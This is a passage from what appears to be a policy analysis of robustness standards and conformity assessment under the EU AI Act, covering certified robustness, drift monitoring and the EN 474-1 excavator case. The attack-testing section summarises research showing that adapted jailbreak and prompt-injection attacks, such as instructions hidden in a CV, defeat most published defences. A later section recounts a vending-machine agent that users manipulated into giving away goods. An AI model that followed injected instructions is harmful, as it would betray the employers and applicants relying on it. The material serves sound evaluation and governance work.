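4. Find p, a lower bound on the probability that the original classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and calculate the radius.

With two classes, the radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 and R ≈ 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

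The proof works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes for a given shift. Even then, the winning label's share after a shift of length d is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 1.0 could reduce the share from 99% to 63% at worst, so the answer stays the same. The guarantee ends at a shift of 1.16, where the worst-case share reaches 50%.

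The tester can only estimate p. If 299 noisy copies all receive the same label, the formula for 299 tests gives 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99. Although the theorem is exact, applying it to a product therefore carries a small, known chance of error.

The distance R is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Cohen and colleagues explain that a distance of 1.0 could mean changing one pixel by 255 levels, the full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, so the certified radius of 1.16, spread evenly over all of them, changes each value by less than one level. Brightening the whole image by 10 levels moves it a distance of about 15, which is 13 times the certified radius.

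Fog changes almost every pixel by much more than that, and a new scanner may too. The foggy image lies far outside the certified region, where the theorem neither guarantees nor rules out a correct answer. A tester could calculate a new radius around the foggy image, but this would only show that the classifier gives the same answer for images close to it, even if that answer is wrong, as when it mistakes a lorry for open road.

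The guarantee also reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested smoothed classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a certified radius of at least 0.5, 49% of the answers were both correct and guaranteed, and the classifier got 67% of unaltered images right. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%.

A standard could nevertheless use a certified radius as a requirement, because the radius is defined and calculated in a way that another laboratory can reproduce, much like the distance between a guard and a blade. But the guard distance can be based on the known reach of an arm, whereas a Euclidean distance between two images corresponds to few of the things that go wrong in a hospital or on a road.

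### Attack testing

Most developers judge a system's resistance to deliberate manipulation by attack testing, in which a tester looks for inputs that make the system fail and reports how often the attempts succeed. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if all attacks fail, Cohen and colleagues point out, the test shows only that those particular attacks did not work.

Defences have repeatedly passed the tests used at the time and later failed. Early tests on image classifiers used known attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Later researchers studied how each defence worked and adapted the attack to it, often with simple changes, and many defences failed.

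The same thing has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences. Some aimed to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules. Others aimed to stop prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a CV sent to a recruitment filter. Developers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks let through more than 95% of the adapted ones.

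These results show how an attacker with time, skill and ample computing power would fare. Nasr and colleagues chose not to address how much effort a successful attack takes, so a defence that failed their test may still deter a casual attacker. They also used different test sets for different defences and warn that the figures may not be comparable.

AI now makes new attacks easier to develop. *Claudini*, published in March 2026, describes how AI agents produced attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, without human involvement. It also found that the agents did much worse without a library of earlier methods to build on. A fixed list of attacks in a standard could therefore go out of date within months, and publishing the list would show attackers which methods every compliant product had been tested against.

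The ISO/IEC draft has two sentences on measuring adversarial robustness. A tester can measure the share of inputs that the system misclassifies when an attacker may change each input by up to a fixed amount. The draft lists a few optional attack methods, two of which date from 2018 or earlier. It doesn't specify how strong the attack must be or require the tester to adapt it to the defence, so a provider could run a weak attack, report a low error rate and still comply with this clause.

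A better clause would specify the tester's knowledge of the system, level of access, computing budget and number of attempts. It would also require attacks designed for the particular defence. Even then, the result would depend on the tester's skill, so, unlike two inspectors measuring a machine guard, two competent laboratories could reach different conclusions about the same product.

### What current models achieve

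RobustBench is a public catalogue of image classifiers trained to resist attacks. It tests them all with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and by up to 4 levels on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed RobustBench's 186 entries. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four strong ImageNet models.

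| Test and models | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of 98 models | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust model | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, average of 30 models | 73.1% | 46.7% |
| ImageNet, best of the four models | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The models in the catalogue date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. On these figures, a standard that required 90% accuracy under attack would exclude every model in either test, while a 50% requirement would admit a model that gets half the images wrong under attack.

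Robustness to attack also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared the ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design and found the robust ones 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average on unaltered images. This puts Article 15's requirements for accuracy and robustness in conflict. A hospital that buys a robust model accepts more misread scans in return for protection against attacks that may never happen. The law does not specify how much accuracy a provider may give up for robustness.

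Ordinary disturbances can also make AI models less reliable. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large image models from OpenAI and Meta that other companies can build products on. They applied nine kinds of common change, including file compression and adjustments to brightness and contrast, and found the models "generally non-robust". The changes also reduced the accuracy of applications built on the models, so a provider can inherit a weakness from a component it didn't develop. But Liu and colleagues also found a retraining method that made the models more robust without making them less useful.

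An average over several disturbances can hide large differences. In a test of CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, accuracy across 15 kinds of simulated image damage averaged 25.7%. It was 55.0% for changes in brightness, 37.0% for fog and 13.0% for one kind of random noise. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a technique that raised the average by 0.6 points. A rival technique improved accuracy in fog by 1.7 points but reduced it under that noise by 3.4 points. Under a requirement for average robustness, a small gain from either technique would count as an improvement, even if a customer's images mostly contained the kind of noise that the rival technique handled worse.

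A model that resists small changes doesn't necessarily classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust models gave different answers with high confidence, and asked 60 people to choose between them. The four models matched people's choices about half the time, but their average had to be 50% because each choice matched exactly one of the two disagreeing models.

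Seventeen other robust models that played no part in creating the pictures provide a fairer comparison. Their classifications matched people's 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. The pictures were artificial and deliberately difficult, but the results show that a model can pass a respected robustness test and still place the boundary between categories differently from its users.

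### What benchmarks can add

Article 15(2) tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks, which are shared tests with fixed data and rules. If every provider of recruitment filters had to run the same set of altered CVs, an employer could compare the results, which it can't do when providers design their own tests.

Tamponi and colleagues note that the Act does not specify what counts as a suitable benchmark or who should create and maintain it. Existing benchmarks also measure different things. RobustBench covers deliberate attacks, while WILDS covers changes in the data, such as images from new places. Neither was designed to show whether a particular medical device is good enough for its patients.

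Developers can also tune their products to a known test, and benchmarks may become obsolete within months, as Tamponi and colleagues warn. Both problems would be smaller if a public laboratory kept the test data secret and renewed it regularly, but somebody would have to pay for this and take responsibility for each new version. Common benchmarks are most promising where many products do the same job under similar conditions, such as reading chest X-rays.

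### A required method with declared limits

One reply to these difficulties is that a standard can require a method instead of a universal threshold, and let each provider declare the limits within which its system works. The Joint Research Centre expects something like this for the AI Act, the ISO/IEC draft already takes this form, and machinery standards treat software in a similar way.

Such a standard would place some real demands on providers. They would have to consider disturbances they might prefer to ignore, commit to a threshold before seeing the results, and publish figures that others could check. An inspector who repeated the test and got a worse result would have evidence against the product.

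Testing also reveals faults that a document review can miss. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt an emotion recognition system from an art installation and assessed it against a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Technical testing revealed inconsistent performance and gaps in the testing procedures, which they then corrected. The trial covered only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, and the same team improved the system and judged the result. It therefore supports the view that testing helps willing developers, but it is weaker evidence that self-assessment restrains unwilling ones.

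A bad product can satisfy a pure method standard. Suppose the provider of a recruitment filter declares that up to 30% of the shortlist may change when CVs arrive as scans. It gives a reason, runs the test properly and measures 25%, so the filter meets its threshold. If the Commission had cited the standard for the whole of Article 15(4), an authority would have to presume that the filter was robust enough to comply, although no one outside the company had judged whether 25% was acceptable.

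Checklists can have even less content. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates Article 15 into checks on matters such as stress tests, simulated attacks and a human fallback. The checks mostly establish whether the provider has carried out an activity or has a safeguard in place, and they include no pass marks. The paper presents the list as a reusable reference, not a complete set of rules. If a standard adopted it unchanged, an auditor could mark stress testing as done even if the system had failed the test.

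One way to give the declared limits more force is to add a minimum. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes this formula for the pass rate that a system must reach:

required rate = the higher of (minimum) and (claimed rate − tolerated loss)

If the minimum were 90%, a provider that claims 95% and tolerates a loss of 3 points would have to reach 92%. If the provider tolerated a loss of 20 points, the claim minus the loss would be only 75%, so the 90% minimum would apply instead. The provider chooses both the claim and the tolerated loss, so only the minimum protects the public from a provider that claims little or tolerates a large loss.

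*Governance-as-Code* would take the minimum from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The second option requires the standards committee to set that minimum. If the standard leaves providers to choose their own limits, it can't also supply the minimum that stops them from setting those limits too low. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) expects the standard to leave the difficult choices to providers and, in the end, to the authorities, because European standards bodies usually avoid deciding such questions of value.

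A standard can still specify much of a robustness test without setting one threshold for all AI. For a particular use, it can list the disturbances that every provider must test for, how to produce them, the sample size and the confidence level. It can require separate results for each disturbance, so that good performance in bright light doesn't hide poor performance in fog. It can also set a minimum level of performance where the committee has enough evidence about harm to justify one. Most of this requires vertical standards, because the disturbances that matter for X-rays differ greatly from those that matter for CVs.

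If the committee can't agree on a minimum, the standard's Annex Z, the table that matches its clauses to the law, could list only the duty to test a system and report its robustness, and leave out the duty to reach an appropriate level. A provider who followed the standard would be presumed to have tested and reported properly, but would still have to show that its 25% was good enough. Companies would get less legal certainty than they want from a harmonised standard, and authorities would not have to presume that a limit was appropriate merely because the provider had chosen it.

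## What happens to a conformity assessment when the system learns or its surroundings change?

A robustness test measures a system as it was on the day of the test, and a conformity assessment has the same limit because it takes place before sale. This suits a machine guard, which changes little afterwards. An AI system can stop matching its assessment in four ways:

- The model keeps learning in use, so its answers change although nobody has released a new version.
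- The provider updates the system, for instance by retraining it on newer data.
- A supplier changes a component, such as the general-purpose language model on which the system runs.
- The system stays the same, but the people, equipment or habits around it change.

Under the AI Act, a system that changes needs a new assessment if the change counts as a substantial modification. A change in its surroundings alone does not trigger a new assessment, so protection then depends mainly on the provider's own monitoring.

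### Three kinds of drift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Drift is a shift that grows over time. To tell the kinds apart, let x stand for an input, such as a CV, and y for the correct answer, such as whether the applicant could do the job. The probability of meeting a particular pair can be written in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

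Here p(x) is how common the input is, and p(y) is how common the answer is. p(y | x) is the probability of the answer given the input, and p(x | y) is the probability of the input given the answer.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example for a recruitment filter |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, p(x) | The right answer for each input | More people apply from abroad, with unfamiliar qualifications |
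| The outcome rate, p(y) | What suitable and unsuitable applicants typically look like | A nearby factory closes, and a larger share of applicants is suitable |
| The relation between input and outcome, p(y given x) | The mix of inputs | The job now involves new software, so the same experience no longer makes an applicant suitable |

A shift in inputs does harm only if the model performs worse on the inputs that have become more common. A shift in the relation between CVs and the right answers is the hardest to notice, because the CVs can look exactly as before.

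A change in how common a condition is can make a system that detects it less useful without reducing the system's accuracy. Suppose a hospital alarm detects 80% of patients with a dangerous infection and wrongly alerts for 10% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 patients are infected, it gives 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones. If only 20 of the next 1,000 are infected, it gives 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones. The share of correct alerts falls from 47% to 14%, and nurses may start to ignore them. Yet overall accuracy rises from 89.0% to 89.8%, so a provider that tracked only accuracy would see an improvement.

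### How systems have fared in use

The Epic Sepsis Model, from the American health software company Epic, estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model scored 0.63 for how well it ranked patients with sepsis above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

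This study showed that a model can perform much worse in a new place than its developer reported. It couldn't show whether the model got worse over time, because there was no earlier measurement from Michigan to compare with. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis.

The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers observe drift as it happened. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients who set off the Epic alarm each day more than doubled, from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had postponed routine operations and were admitting people with a new disease, so the model was scoring a different mix of patients. The study did not establish how many alerts were correct, but the increase alone adds greatly to the staff's work.

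Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four common types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and reported that performance deteriorated over time in 91% of cases (*Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, 2022). They simulated deployment on historical data and never retrained the models, so a provider that updates its system regularly may do much better.

Data drift and a fall in performance don't always coincide. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues (2024) used the arrival of Covid-19 to test drift detectors on chest X-rays. They found that performance alone was a poor indicator of data drift, and that detection depended heavily on sample size. A provider therefore needs to monitor both the data and the system's performance.

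Such studies are possible because hospitals usually find out eventually which patients had sepsis. Employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so comparable evidence on recruitment filters is much harder to produce.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that EU law has similar definitions for machinery and for the cybersecurity of digital products. In each case, the legislators wanted to cover changes that in effect make the product a new one.

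A substantially modified AI system needs a new assessment even if only its current user keeps using it, according to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The Blue Guide allows manufacturers to reuse tests and documents on aspects that the modification does not affect, so the provider does not have to repeat all the earlier work.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, shows how hard it can be to classify a change. In its example, a retailer buys a filter that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the filter to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified system and take on the provider's duties.

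Smaller changes are less clear. The retailer might use the filter for all its vacancies, or retrain it every year on the past year's applications. It might also use the vendor's settings to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. CERRE notes that this last change can alter the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

CERRE wants the Commission's AI Office to publish criteria, a typology of changes and lists of examples, because the Act leaves much to interpretation. It also wants routine updates to remain outside the regime, so that companies aren't deterred from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series, and they would benefit from easy updates. But the concern is reasonable, since a rule that made every retraining expensive would encourage providers to keep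 outdated models in service.

### Changes planned in advance

Because the definition exempts planned changes, whether a changed system needs a new assessment often depends on what the provider wrote down before the sale. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes the result as an "envelope" of allowed updates, which can cover periodic retraining as well as continuous learning.

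For the recruitment filter, a good envelope might permit retraining every three months on the same kinds of data. Each new version would have to score at least 94% on a fixed test set and keep differences between groups of applicants within stated limits. If a new version failed, the provider would keep the old one. An inspector could check each of these conditions.

A bad envelope would look similar in the documentation. A provider could declare in advance that accuracy may vary between 70% and 100%, and almost any retraining would then count as planned. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. The filter's provider assesses its own system, so nobody outside the company has to approve the envelope before sale.

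Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose a provider's plan allows each update to reduce accuracy by up to half a percentage point. After twelve updates, a filter that began at 95% could be at 89%, even though every update complied with the plan. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether small updates have together amounted to a substantial modification, but warns of the extra burden. A provider could achieve much the same by comparing each version with the one it originally assessed. It would only need to keep the original test results and a suitable test set.

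A limit on accuracy also may not reveal the feedback loops that Article 15(4) requires providers to reduce. In such a loop, a filter may reject more and more suitable applicants while its measured accuracy stays high, so the provider would also have to examine some of the rejections.

### When a supplier changes the model

Many providers build their systems on another company's general-purpose model. In another of CERRE's examples, the vendor of the recruitment filter replaces this model with a newer version, and this significantly affects the filter's accuracy. Whether the replacement is a substantial modification depends on whether the vendor anticipated it in the initial assessment. A vendor that writes only "we will use newer versions" in its plan has anticipated the replacement but given no reason to expect that the new model will work as well. The plan would be more useful if it named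 the tests a new version must pass first.

A provider that accesses the model over the internet may not control when the model changes. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. In July 2026 the European Union added AI models to the list of supplies that need such an agreement and made breaches subject to fines. But according to CERRE, the Act still contains little on how companies should notify one another of modifications. The parties therefore have to settle in the contract how long the supplier will keep the old version available and how much notice it will give of changes.

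Contracts do not help much if the systems have no direct commercial link. CERRE describes a hospital that uses several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another monitors patients on the ward afterwards. The ward alarm is more sensitive for patients with a high risk score and less sensitive for the rest, which reduces false alarms.

The vendor of the first system then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients. The update follows a plan declared in advance and makes the scores more accurate for elderly people, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward alarm now receives different scores from those its vendor validated it on, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither vendor has necessarily broken a rule, and only the hospital can see both systems at work.

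### When nobody changes the system

An unchanged model does not need a new assessment when its surroundings drift, however badly it performs, because only a change to the system can count as a substantial modification. The provider must still ensure that the system performs consistently throughout its lifecycle. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret the robustness requirement as demanding resilience against disruptions to performance. A provider with reason to believe that its system no longer complies must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, but this duty depends on somebody noticing the problem.

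Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a monitoring plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The amendments of July 2026 replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for recruitment filters begin. Providers can therefore tailor monitoring to their organisation, but they can also choose how much deterioration calls for action.

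Researchers have begun to write questions that a plan should answer. For recruitment systems, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes questions about how the plan detects data drift and falling performance, and what ensures that the results lead to corrective action. The checklist by Buscemi and colleagues includes confirming that the provider monitors data changes and evaluates how the system behaves under them. An inspector could use such questions to identify a plan with no content.

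*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) objects to the form of the assessment. A CE marking has no expiry date, and the Act does not specify how long the claim behind it holds or with what confidence. The paper instead proposes a claim with a stated error rate and time limit, which the provider would have to support with fresh evidence. This would deal with drift in an unchanged model, because the claim would lapse by itself. The proposal would also treat any change to a system's configuration as a substantial modification, which is much stricter than the present law and could make even a minor repair costly.

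Under the present rules, a provider can have a reason to leave a deteriorating model alone, because retraining it might count as a substantial modification, while doing nothing never does. The incentive is stronger for older systems. If a provider puts a type of recruitment filter on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to that type only once its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling new copies until then. A filter launched in November 2027 for private employers could remain in use for ten years without any duty under the Act to monitor its drift. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

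### How many cases it takes to notice a fall

Suppose the recruitment filter was right about 95% of applicants when its provider assessed it, and the provider wants to know whether accuracy has fallen to 92%. It takes a random sample of recent decisions for which it has labels, meaning the correct answers. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of cases it needs is

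n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.92 × 0.08)) ÷ (0.95 − 0.92)]² ≈ 383

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations for a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the fall. Among 383 decisions, the provider should expect about 19 errors if accuracy is still 95%, and about 31 if it has fallen to 92%. It should raise the alarm at 27 or more errors.

A large employer may make 383 decisions in a week, but it takes longer to learn which were right. Suppose the filter handles 2,000 applicants a month, and the employer learns the right answer for 100 of them six months later, when their probation ends. Collecting 383 such cases takes almost four months, and the last answers arrive almost ten months after accuracy fell. By then the filter has made about 590 more wrong decisions than it would have at 95% accuracy. If accuracy declines gradually, detection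 takes even longer, because the sample mixes months of higher and lower accuracy.

People who complete a probation period are also a poor sample, because the filter recommended all of them. Their results show some of the unsuitable people it recommended, but none of the suitable people it rejected.

Detecting a change in rare failures takes far more data. If a dangerous error occurs once in 1,000 cases and its rate doubles, the same formula shows that the provider needs about 8,000 labelled cases to detect the change, and an exact calculation gives somewhat more. Collecting 8,000 cases at 100 a month would take nearly seven years. Changes that affect small groups are also hard to detect. If the fall from 95% to 92% occurs among applicants who make up a tenth of the total, the provider needs about 3,830 labelled cases overall to detect it.

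Frequent testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a provider that repeats it on twelve separate samples has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing has changed (1 − 0.95¹²). The provider can require stronger evidence before each alarm, but then it needs more cases or will miss more real falls.

Inputs are available immediately, so the provider can compare this month's CVs with the training data without waiting for labels. This comparison can reveal an influx of foreign qualifications within days, but it cannot show that the job itself has changed, and it will also flag many harmless differences.

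### Medical devices in America and learning machines in Europe

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also allows planned changes. A manufacturer can submit what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan together with its application to sell a device. According to the agency's guidance of December 2024, the plan should have three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
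- a protocol for each change, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way users receive the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. This closely resembles Article 43(4), but an outside authority reads the American plan before it takes effect. In the EU, a notified body could do the same for a medical device or a biometric system that it assesses, but the provider of a recruitment filter approves its own plan.

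Notified bodies will also need the right expertise. The 2026 amendments introduced codes that describe which kinds of AI a notified body may assess. One code covers systems that learn from their environment, and another covers emerging technologies, including AI agents.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is stricter than the AI Act about learning. Its list of the most dangerous products includes safety components that use machine learning and have what it calls "self-evolving behaviour". Makers of these components must involve a notified body even if they follow harmonised standards. Their risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the system evolves in the way they intended.

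The Regulation also limits what the machine may learn. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time.

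These limits work because the space in which a robot arm may move is measurable, and a separate device such as a light curtain can enforce its edge while the arm learns a faster way to stack boxes. The provider of a recruitment filter can only limit how far its results may change, and has to measure those results on applicants whose suitability is often unknown.

The rules for machinery are still incomplete. In July 2026 the EU decided that most of the AI Act's requirements would reach machinery through the Machinery Regulation instead of applying directly. The Commission must add these requirements, including the duty to monitor products after sale, to the Regulation by 2 August 2028. No harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. Until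 such standards exist, manufacturers may rely on standards cited under the AI Act, so a weak robustness standard could also affect machines.

### Drift in AI agents

AI agents can plan and carry out a series of actions with little human involvement, such as screening CVs, arranging interviews and writing to applicants. An agent can store memories and adjust its plans to the results of earlier actions, so its behaviour may change even though the underlying model's weights stay the same. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) calls this "runtime behavioral drift" and considers where expected adaptation ends and substantial modification begins. It found that, as of April 2026, the AI Office had issued no guidance on the subject.

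Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its drift is untraceable. A provider that records which memories and tools an agent used can compare its behaviour over time and delete a memory that caused a problem. Without those records, the provider cannot show that the agent stayed within its plan. They advise providers to begin by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects.

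In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that better records would be enough. They argue that the Act tacitly assumes a system has clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks, which may not be true of agents. They also think accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor measures of an agent's performance, although robustness comes closest to the real concern.

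They cite an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. The first version, in early 2025, lost money. A later version, with newer models and better oversight tools, did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. This was an informal trial with low stakes, and AI models have improved since. Still, it shows that an agent that works well with one group of users can fail with another, so an assessment in Anthropic's offices would have predicted little about how the system performed at the Journal.

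The problem is smaller for an agent with a narrow task. If an agent can only propose interview times, its provider can list every permitted action and block the rest. The provider cannot make such a list for an agent that can write its own code or choose its own tools, so a test before sale covers a much smaller share of what that agent may do.

### What a standard could specify

A harmonised standard can make the duties related to substantial modification measurable, though it cannot change the legal definition of the term. The robustness standard and the quality management standard could share the task of setting these measures, since a provider's monitoring is part of its quality management system.

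| Subject | What the standard could require |
|---|---|
| Triggers | A list of changes that require new tests, such as a new source of data, a new supplier model or a different cut-off, and a fall in performance that requires action |
| Monitoring | A minimum sample, a maximum rate of false alarms, separate results for important groups and a deadline for detecting a stated fall |
| Limits on learning | Outer limits measured from the version originally assessed, so that small losses cannot accumulate unnoticed |
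| Suppliers | A fixed version of the model, or enough notice to test a new one before it enters service |
| Rollback | A working copy of the last version that passed, and a time limit for restoring it |

The numbers would have to differ between uses. A deadline of one month may be realistic for a system that reads scans, if specialists check the results within days. The recruitment filter's provider would miss that deadline if it waited for new hires to finish their probation. The standard could instead require experienced recruiters to review a random sample of CVs, including rejected ones, without seeing the filter's output. At 15 minutes each, 383 CVs would take about 96 hours. Recruiters make mistakes too, so their judgement is only a substitute for the true outcome, but it would give the provider some evidence about the people the filter rejected.

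Rollback works if an update caused the fall in performance, because the previous version is still good. If the world has changed instead, the previous version is even further out of date, and the standard would need to require another fallback, such as having recruiters read the applications themselves until the provider has retrained and retested the filter.

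## How is a wrong standard found and corrected, and how fast?

Any limit a committee writes into a robustness standard may prove too lax. The Commission can remove the presumption of conformity from a faulty clause without waiting for a better text. In one machinery case this took ten months from the formal objection, but an acceptable replacement took another eight and a half years. The objection came only after people had died, whereas a faulty AI system may harm many people without leaving such obvious evidence.

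### Ways to challenge a standard

Under Article 11 of the 2012 standardisation Regulation, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it considers that a harmonised standard does not fully meet the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission consults experts, then keeps the citation, restricts it or withdraws it, and can ask the standards body for a revision. The Article sets no deadline. Companies, trade unions and injured people cannot lodge an objection, so they have to persuade a government or Parliament to lodge one.

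Under the safeguard procedure, a national authority that finds a dangerous product with a CE marking must act against it and inform the Commission, which decides whether the measure was justified. The authority must also state the cause, which may be a shortcoming in the standard. The AI Act has a similar procedure. If the Commission attributes an AI system's failure to a harmonised standard, it must open the Article 11 procedure against that standard. An authority can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

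CEN and CENELEC review each standard at least every five years, though a review may leave the text unchanged. A new law can force a wider check. By April 2026, the standards bodies had submitted 665 analyses of gaps between existing standards and the new Machinery Regulation's requirements, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

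### What an excavator driver can see

EN 474-1, the general safety standard for earth-moving machinery, relied on a 2006 test, ISO 5006, to check the driver's view. KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, describes the method in *Standardization of earthmoving machinery*. The driver had to be able to see a test object at every point one metre from the machine, and the tester checked for blind spots on a circle with a radius of 12 metres. The object was 1.5 metres tall, so a machine could pass even if its driver could not see a worker kneeling beside it.

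A German citizen sent the European Parliament two petitions about fatal accidents with machines built to the standard. The Commission examined the standard with the member states and concluded that it did not ensure that drivers had a sufficient view (*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27*, 2015). The decision does not date the petitions, but the trade magazine iVT International wrote in 2015 that the matter went back several years.

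| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2013 | The Commission cites the 2013 edition |
| 27 March 2014 | The Commission notifies a formal objection to the visibility rules |
| 3 July 2014 | The standards committees begin work on a solution |
| 28 January 2015 | The visibility clause loses its presumption of conformity |
| 2017 | ISO publishes a revised visibility test |
| 2018 | CEN amends EN 474-1, but it still falls short for hydraulic excavators |
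| October 2021 | The Commission cites the next edition with a restriction that confuses two separate faults |
| April 2022 | The Commission separates the two faults and keeps the restriction on excavator visibility |
| 2 August 2023 | The Commission cites the 2022 edition without a visibility restriction |

The correction took more than nine years from the formal objection, and longer from the first petition. The 2014 dates come from CECE (2017), the association of European construction equipment makers, and the last step is in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023).

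In the meantime, makers had to assess visibility directly against the law. To help them, national market surveillance authorities made five recommendations, including a preference for direct views over mirrors or cameras and a test object one metre tall where necessary. CECE's *What to do with the restriction of harmonised standard EN 474-1:2006* (2016) objected that the one-metre object was not technically feasible for every machine. CECE considered the problem solved after the new test of 2017, which its *Operators field of view* says "successfully addressed" all five points. The European Commission disagreed about hydraulic excavators. Its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1813* (2021) attributed the fault to how the general standard worked together with the separate part on excavators. A horizontal AI standard combined with a vertical one could fail in the same way.

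The restriction did not apply to machines already sold. Their owners had to add mirrors or cameras only if an assessment of the building site showed a need. To reassure readers, CECE also pointed out that no market surveillance authority had taken safeguard action over visibility. But this also suggests that inspectors had missed or tolerated a fault that a private citizen had noticed.

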